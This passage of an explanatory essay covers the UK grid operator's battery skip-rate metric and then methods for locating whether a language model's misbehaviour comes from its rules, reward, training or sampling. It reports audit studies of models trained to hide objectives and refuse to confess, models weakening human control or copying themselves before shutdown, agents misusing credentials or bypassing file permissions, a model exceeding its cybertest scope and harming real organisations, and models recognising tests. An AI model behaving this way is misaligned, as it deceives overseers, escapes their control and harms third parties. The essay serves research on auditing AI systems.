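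The two sides disagree about which stage to use. The Electricity Storage Network (2025) wants targets based on stages 0 and 1, and wants the control room to skip low-carbon units no more often than gas plants. NESO prefers stage 5 because it best reflects what engineers could have used at the time. In the letter *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, NESO's director of system operations, Dyke (2026), set a single target of 30 percent at stage 5 for the first half of 2026. He declined to set separate targets for each technology or to include carbon emissions, which he argued prices should already reflect. Better dispatch software would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the specification.

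### New dispatch software

In December 2023, the operator introduced the Open Balancing Platform, which optimizes instructions to batteries and other small units and can send hundreds of instructions with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the average daily volume dispatched from batteries rose by 425 percent and the number of instructions to them by 1,347 percent. For other small units, volume rose by 31 percent and instructions by 72 percent.

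We would expect this if the number of instructions had been limiting the use of batteries, but other things changed along with the software. Owners were building more batteries, and NESO assigned extra control room staff to battery dispatch and extended the limit on battery instructions from 15 minutes to 30.

LCP Delta's skip rates are better evidence than volume alone of whether the control room was choosing more economically, and they were calculated by the same method before and after the launch. The stage 3 rate for battery offers fell from 93 percent in 2023 to 83 percent in the first seven months of 2024, and the rate for battery bids fell from 94 to 78 percent. The improvement was real but much smaller than the growth in volume suggests.

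### Skip rates in 2025 and 2026

NESO's main figure is the Post System Action rate at stage 5 for all technologies. It cannot be compared with the industry's 80 percent, which covered only large batteries and used a different method. Dyke reports in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that NESO's rate fell from 43 percent in January 2025 to 32 percent in December 2025. The average for the first half of 2026 was 31 percent, just above the target. The rate then rose to 39 percent in July, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026).

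The rise may reflect seasonal conditions rather than a loss of the earlier progress. July 2026 was still 2.4 percentage points better than July 2025. NESO suggests that the control room sometimes committed slower plants early and held batteries back for flexibility, then did not need them when conditions changed. It also links the summer's higher rates to periods of low or negative prices.

The overall rate does not show the difference between technologies. In the table, "cheapest mix" means the volume the control room would have taken from batteries if it had always chosen the cheapest available options.

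| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries in the cheapest mix | 138 GWh | 374 GWh |
| Batteries skipped | 61 GWh | 166 GWh |
| Battery skip rate | 44% | 44% |
| Skip rate for large gas plants | 38% | 26% |

The control room used far more battery power than a year earlier, but it skipped the same share of the battery power it should have used. It skipped large gas plants less often than before, so the gap between the two skip rates grew from 6 to 18 percentage points. July may have been an unusual month, since ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the battery skip rate fell from 49 percent in the first half of 2025 to 38 percent in the first half of 2026.

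### The search for causes

NESO also investigated why skips happen. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* describes this root cause analysis, which focused on skips that remained after the exclusions. Workshops and an initial look at the data produced a list of possible causes. Analysts then tested 25 hypotheses in three main ways:

- They measured how closely each factor, such as forecast error, moved together with skips, including after a delay.
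- They tested whether past values of the factor helped to predict later skips.
- They built statistical models of many factors at once to estimate what would happen to skips if one factor changed and the others did not.

They rated an effect as strong if, for example, it changed the skip rate by more than 2 percent or involved more than 5 percent of the skipped volume. They rated it as weak if it changed the rate by less than 0.5 percent or involved less than 1 percent of the volume. The table groups the main results by where the fault would be.

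| Where the fault would lie | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Ignores that some units must stay ready to correct the grid's frequency | Strong |
| Measure | Ignores that some units are under contract to provide reserve power | Strong |
| Measure | Ignores that some pumped storage is spinning in readiness | Moderate |
| Measure | Ignores how quickly units can change their output | Weak |
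| Dispatch | Accepts a more expensive unit in a different zone | Strong |
| Dispatch | Follows poor advice from the older software | Moderate |
| Dispatch | Follows poor solutions from the Open Balancing Platform | Moderate |
| Dispatch | Loses its communication link with a unit | Moderate |
| Dispatch | Depends on which engineer is on duty | Weak |
| Data | Wind forecasts are wrong | Moderate |
| Data | Demand forecasts are wrong | Weak |

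NESO found that the largest effects came from how the skip rate is measured. A battery that must stay ready to correct the grid's frequency can't freely sell its power, so skipping it is not a mistake. NESO has changed its method to account for frequency response and plans to do the same for reserve contracts. Such changes can lower the reported skip rate even if the control room's decisions stay the same, so comparisons over time need a consistent method.

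The strong effect of zones, by contrast, suggests a real fault in dispatch. If software or engineers balance each zone separately, they can accept an expensive offer in one while a cheaper offer goes unused in another. This resembles planning for robots one at a time. NESO is monitoring the problem as it upgrades its systems. Individual engineers had only a weak effect, which suggests that personal preferences for gas plants are not a major cause, although NESO warns that this part of the analysis had clear limitations.

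Adding up these ratings would not show what share of skips each cause explains. The causes overlap, many relationships were irregular or contradictory, and the analysis of several factors together was inconclusive. NESO compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models, so some apparent effects could be due to chance. The analysts found one likely case, a correlation between skips and purchases of reserve that largely disappeared in more detailed modelling. NESO also has an interest in finding that the measure exaggerates its errors, though it did report faults in its own software.

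### Cheapest now or cheapest over the day

Some skips occur because NESO's method treats every five-minute period separately, while the control room tries to keep costs low over the whole day. If an engineer saves a battery's energy for an expensive evening, the method may therefore count a skip in the afternoon. The root cause analysis found that keeping spare capacity before the evening peak had a moderate effect on skips, with a clear relationship for some units. A five-minute comparison cannot show whether saving the energy was worthwhile, and therefore whether the skip was a fault.

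Batteries behind an overloaded line raise a similar problem. The control room may accept a battery's bid to stop exporting, but the battery still has its energy and can try to export again in the next period, so the control room has to intervene again. Stopping the battery can be the cheapest action each time and still raise the total cost of managing the overload. Engineers therefore sometimes pass over such batteries, and NESO records these decisions as skips.

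In October 2026, NESO began a consultation on possible rules for these batteries. One would have the control room use generators before batteries behind a constraint, and another would limit how many times each battery could charge and discharge while the constraint lasts. Either rule would add to the specification a judgement that engineers now make case by case. Battery owners could then challenge the rule, and auditors would no longer have to infer it from the control room's decisions.

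## Telling optimizer faults from specification faults in language models

Observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to distinguish its goals from the way it pursues them. The developers of a language model also know its written rules and its reward, and can run or retrain it under different conditions, so they can find out by experiment where a value such as privacy was lost. Most current audits measure whether a model misbehaves but do not identify the cause.

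### Four layers

A value passes through four layers before it affects an answer.

| Layer | What it does | How privacy can be lost there |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Describe how the model should behave | The rules leave privacy out or contradict each other about it |
| Reward | Scores answers during training | The scoring model does not treat a home address as private |
| Training | Adjusts the model to earn more reward | Training stops before privacy improves, or rescaling the rewards reduces its influence |
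| Sampling | Turns the model's probabilities into an answer | The model gives a discreet answer 45 percent of the time, but greedy decoding never selects it |

The written rules and the reward belong to the specification, and training and sampling belong to the optimizer. But the reward is also a surrogate for the written rules, so whether a bad reward counts as a specification fault or an optimizer fault depends on whether the developers treat the rules or the reward as the stated objective. It is clearer to say whether the fault is in the rules, the reward, training or sampling.

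Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgement. A document that leaves the balance between two values to the model's judgement specifies no weight for either, so an auditor has little to measure the model against.

### Audits of the written rules

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) check the OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. They audit the text without testing any model. Their program, VeriSpec, divides it into 405 rules, each with the conditions that trigger it and the behaviour it requires. The Model Spec gives every rule one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one, so two rules can be inconsistent only if they have the same level. There must also be a situation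 that triggers both rules and in which no response could satisfy both, even after allowing for exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document.

The rules form more than 80,000 pairs, so VeriSpec sorts related rules into 32 groups and uses a language model to look for conflicts within each group. The model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one of them, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error and wants only the code back. One rule is that the model should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change, and another is that code should run.

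A confirmed conflict between two rules is a fault in the written rules, because no optimizer could satisfy both. But a particular bad answer may not have come from that conflict. The method also detects only contradictions, so it would miss a document that consistently gave privacy too little priority.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for faulty rules by studying how models behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to 12 models from four companies. A language model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and they used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. Three other models then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The table shows how often a majority of the judges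 found an answer non-compliant or ambiguous, in samples of 1,000 requests.

| Requests | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. The examples they examine support this, but the totals are weaker evidence than they appear. Among random requests on which at least one model fails, all five fail 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent in the bottom row. Most of the increase in joint failures therefore occurs alongside a general increase in failures, which could have many causes.

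Xie and colleagues object that models may disagree because they differ in training or ability. Models may also all handle a faulty rule the same way, in which case they won't disagree. High disagreement helps in deciding which rules to read closely, but it does not show which layer is at fault.

### Audits of behaviour

Other audits take the rules as given and measure how well a model follows them. In *SpecEval* (2025), one model writes test prompts for each rule, the audited model answers them and a third model judges the answers. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present OpenAI's own tests of this kind. The accompanying code, *model spec evals*, draws 20 answers to each prompt and grades each answer five times, keeping the median grade. *Constitutional Adherence* describes a similar evaluation of Claude in 40 areas where the behavior prescribed by Anthropic's constitution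 differs from what a generally well-behaved model would do. A low score in these tests shows a gap between the rules and the answers, but not whether it arose in the reward, in training or in sampling.

A different kind of audit looks for goals that a model conceals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which lacked that access, did not. Training data can help an auditor locate a fault as well as detect it, because the auditor may find the documents from which the model learned the behaviour.

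For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test such audits. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training had taught it not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each session. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of sessions. The best tool, which has another model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent.

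Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. On models trained on example conversations and then strongly trained against confessing, the tool's advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* also does not test whether an investigator can tell a training fault from a reward fault, because the researchers planted every behaviour through training examples.

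The newest audits give models simulated jobs and software tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 scenarios, repeated 20 times, that measure how often a model takes an opportunity to weaken human control over it. Some models got the best possible score in a scenario about copying themselves elsewhere only because they did not notice that an approaching shutdown would interrupt their work. A good score can therefore come from poor understanding rather than a sound balance between goals.

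In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), an AI auditor continues recorded real coding sessions and steers them towards a chosen temptation. In 900 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to misuse a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra to bypass file permissions, and Kimi K3 to treat a diagnostic question as an instruction to act. These results show that the models differ, but not which layer caused the differences.

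The cause of an incident can remain in dispute even after a close investigation. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so ignorance of the harm does not fully explain its behaviour. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training had improved these models or the models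 had recognized the test.

### Fixed instructions in an audit of advertising

An older audit of Facebook shows how to separate an optimizer's effect from that of its instructions without seeing inside the optimizer. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought sets of ads that differed only in content. The ads in each set had the same target audience and budget and ran at the same time, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. If delivery had depended on the instructions alone, the ads in each set would have reached similar people.

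In the most extreme cases, the audience for ads for lumber industry jobs was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi company ads was 75 percent Black.

Users' reactions to the ads might have caused this, so the researchers made some images 98 percent transparent. These looked like blank squares to people, but software could still read them. All American adults on Facebook were eligible to see the ads. Ads with hidden images chosen to appeal to men reached an audience that was 58 percent male, compared with 44 percent for images chosen to appeal to women. Since users saw no difference, Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and choosing the audience accordingly.

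Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. They used public voter records to build an audience in which white users lived in one set of regions and Black users in another. For housing ads, they repeated the test with the regions swapped, so that they would not mistake a regional difference in demand for a racial one.

A separate experiment varied only the ad's daily budget. As the budget rose from $1 to $50, the share of men in the audience fell from more than 55 percent to less than 45 percent. This fits the hypothesis that women are more expensive to reach, so ads with small budgets lose the auctions for them.

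The audit traces the skew to Facebook's delivery system rather than the advertiser's targeting, but it does not show that Facebook's optimizer failed. The auction selected ads by a total value that combined the bid with predictions of how users would respond, and a skewed audience may have been the exact optimum of that total. In that case, the fault lies in Facebook's objective or its predictions. An auditor would need the scores Facebook gave each ad to distinguish this from an optimizer failure.

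### A model that reveals too much

A developer auditing its own model has the scores. Suppose a shop trains a model to answer employees' questions about customers, with equal weights on a helpfulness reward and a privacy reward. An employee asks when a parcel will arrive. The customer's record has six fields, and the model can include any combination of them, so there are 64 possible replies. The helpfulness score starts at 0 and the privacy score at 1, and each field included in the reply changes them as follows.

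| Field | Helpfulness gained | Privacy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Order contents | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Home address | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Phone number | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Purchase history | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Payment details | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The model usually gives a long reply with the date, contents, address and phone number. This scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.35 for privacy, an average of 0.625. A short reply with only the date and contents would score 0.60 and 0.85, an average of 0.725.

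The reward may be sound, and the optimizer may have failed to favour the short reply. Alternatively, the scoring model may not classify addresses and phone numbers as private. The long reply would then score 0.85 for privacy and 0.875 in total, making it the exact optimum of a faulty reward. Five tests can help tell these explanations apart.

### Scoring the alternatives

The auditor collects other possible replies, for example by sampling the model again or editing its answer, and scores them both with the reward used in training and by having people or models grade them against the written rules. The table shows what each result would suggest about the short reply.

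| Short reply compared with the long one | Layer probably at fault |
|---|---|
| Better under both the reward and the rules | Training or sampling |
| Worse under the reward but better under the rules | Reward |
| Worse under both, although the developers prefer it on reflection | Written rules |

The model must also have been able to produce the alternative. If only an expert could have written the better answer, the model may lack the ability. A better alternative proves that the delivered answer was not optimal, but an auditor who finds none may not have looked hard enough.

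The main weakness is that nobody can score answers exactly against rules written in prose. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the same 5,000 answers against the Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed on only about 70 percent of the answers, and the share found problematic ranged from 35.5 to 48.1 percent, depending on the judge.

Noise in the grades also makes the top-scoring alternative look better than it is, as it did with the assets in the portfolio example. If grading errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the top grade among 16 equally good alternatives will be about 0.09 too high on average. That is almost as large as the real difference of 0.10 between the short and long replies. The auditor can avoid this error by choosing the best alternative with one set of grades and comparing it with the delivered reply using a new set.

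### Changing the search budget

The auditor can also keep the rules and reward fixed and let the optimizer search more, for example by best-of-N sampling with the training reward as the score. Suppose the model writes the short reply 5 percent of the time and the long one otherwise. The table shows how often best-of-N returns the short reply.

| Replies drawn | Sound reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
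| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | Less than 0.001% |
| 16 | 56% | Almost never |
| 64 | 96% | Almost never |

More search raises average privacy from 0.375 to 0.83 when the reward is sound, but when the reward is faulty, it removes even the few short replies the model used to give. The two explanations therefore predict opposite effects from more search.

The auditor has to measure privacy separately from the reward, because the average training reward rises with more search in both cases. More search can exploit errors in the reward, as happened when models trained to write readable Japanese began writing English. A developer who watched only the reward would conclude that the larger search budget had helped.

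Drawing more replies tests only the sampling budget. To test the training budget, developers can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If privacy is still rising at the last checkpoint, a longer run would probably help. If it has levelled off, the training method may still be at fault. Federated averaging, for example, can converge on the wrong weights however long it runs.

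### Changing the solver, seed or sampling method

If a different optimizer reaches a better result under the same specification, the original optimizer was at fault. Suppose the shop trains the model five times with GRPO, changing only the random seed, and average privacy stays between 0.33 and 0.37. Five runs with another algorithm give between 0.58 and 0.62. Privacy depends much more on the algorithm than on the seed, which suggests a systematic effect. If privacy had varied from 0.2 to 0.7 between seeds, the error would have been largely arbitrary.

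Some algorithms change the effective weights, so a different balance is not necessarily a better one. The auditor should also compare the totals at the stated weights. Testing whether a change to a stated weight affects the result is less conclusive. Liu and colleagues halved the weight on short answers and saw little change, but short answers were still the better choice at the lower weight.

Changing the sampling method takes much less compute than retraining. If greedy decoding always gives the long reply but sampling at temperature 1 gives the short one 45 percent of the time, much of the loss comes from sampling.

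Researchers in integer programming, which covers problems with whole-number decisions, routinely rerun their solvers in this way. In *When Solvers Get Moody*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) ran the solver SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems, changing the seed and the order of variables and constraints each time. On one problem, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 had not finished after four hours. Another problem was on a public list of unsolved problems, and two of the 100 runs solved it, one in about two minutes and the other in almost three hours.

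A few reruns can have similar overall scores even when their individual results differ. *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026) reports one method's results with five seeds. Each seed solved between 385 and 390 problems, but only 376 problems were solved with every seed, while 400 were solved with at least one. The outcome for the other 24 therefore depended on the seed. Similarly, an average privacy score could stay constant across runs while each run leaked different customers' details.

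These studies measure speed and the remaining optimality gap, but not which goal accounts for that gap. To adapt them, an auditor would set a time limit and record each goal's score in every run.

Agreement between optimizers does not rule out an optimizer fault, because the optimizers may share a bias. For example, if the starting model almost never writes the short reply, GRPO and its variants may all fail to reinforce it, and the auditor could mistake their agreement for evidence of a faulty reward.

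### Swapping labels and order

Some changes to a problem should not affect the model's behavior under its specification. The shop could swap customers' names between records or list the fields in a different order. Suppose the model reveals the phone number in 80 percent of replies when it comes first in the record and 40 percent when it comes last. The number is equally private in both positions, so no weight on privacy explains the difference. The auditor should check whether the reward depends on the order. If the reward gives identical replies the same score in both orders, the fault is in training or sampling.

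Integer programming again provides a precedent. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021), the solver SCIP took between 22 and 100 seconds to solve the same problem with its constraints in five different orders. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) notes that such changes can make the search many times larger without changing the best possible value. The usual cause is a tie between next steps that look equally good. The order of the input can determine which one the solver takes, and the searches then diverge. Adegbindin and colleagues found more variability in problems where the same coefficients recur, which probably creates more ties.

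The auditor has to check that the change is irrelevant. Under the OpenAI Model Spec, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, so moving a privacy rule from the developer's message to the user's should affect the answer. A stable result also doesn't prove fairness. In the school example, the solvers rejected the twins whatever the order of the applicants.

### Exact solutions to small cases

With only six fields, a program can score all 64 replies. At equal weights, the short reply scores highest. By inverse optimization, the long reply would be best only if helpfulness had a weight between 0.67 and 0.75. The program then repeats the calculation with the reward model's scores. If the long reply scores highest, the reward is at fault, and if the short reply does, the problem is in training or sampling. Comparing only a few alternatives would depend on the auditor happening to find a better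 reply, but scoring every reply does not.

Results from small cases may not hold for large ones. A record with 20 fields allows more than a million possible replies, and free text allows too many to list. A model could handle a short record perfectly and still reveal too much when summarizing a long correspondence.

Small, tidy problems also look like tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, internal evidence suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

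An auditor could place the small case inside a real work session, as Lim and Neo do with their temptations. In their audits, models said they suspected a test no more often than in the original sessions, though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Such recognition weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

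### Access and current practice

Parts of all five tests are already in use, mostly outside language model audits. Using them to locate a faulty layer in a language model is a proposal, and none of the audits described above combines them.

| Test | Access needed | Established practice | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alternatives | Answers and written rules, plus the reward model to separate reward from training | Grading repeated samples against the rules | Scoring each alternative under both the rules and the reward |
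| Change the search budget | Repeated sampling and the reward model, plus checkpoints to test training | Comparing performance at different budgets | Tracking each goal separately as the budget grows |
| Change the solver, seed or sampler | Sampling settings, plus the ability to retrain | Rerunning integer programs with many seeds | Checking whether the same goal loses under every optimizer |
| Swap labels and order | Permission to send prompts | Reordering integer programs and swapping regions in advertising audits | Checking whether the reward changes along with the answer |
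| Solve small cases exactly | The reward model | Exact benchmarks in electricity scheduling and translation | Finding the best reply under both the stated scores and the reward model's |

An outsider who can only send prompts can swap labels and grade alternatives against published rules. These tests may show that something is wrong, but they rarely show whether the fault is in the reward or the training. Access to the reward model matters most for making that distinction, and using it takes much less compute than retraining.

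Training logs can replace some experiments if they record the sampled answers and a separate score for each goal. If the shop's logs show that short replies appeared regularly and received lower rewards than long ones, the reward is the likely cause. If short replies received higher rewards but rarely appeared, the model had little chance to learn them. A log of only the total reward would show when short replies scored lower, but not whether the privacy score was responsible.
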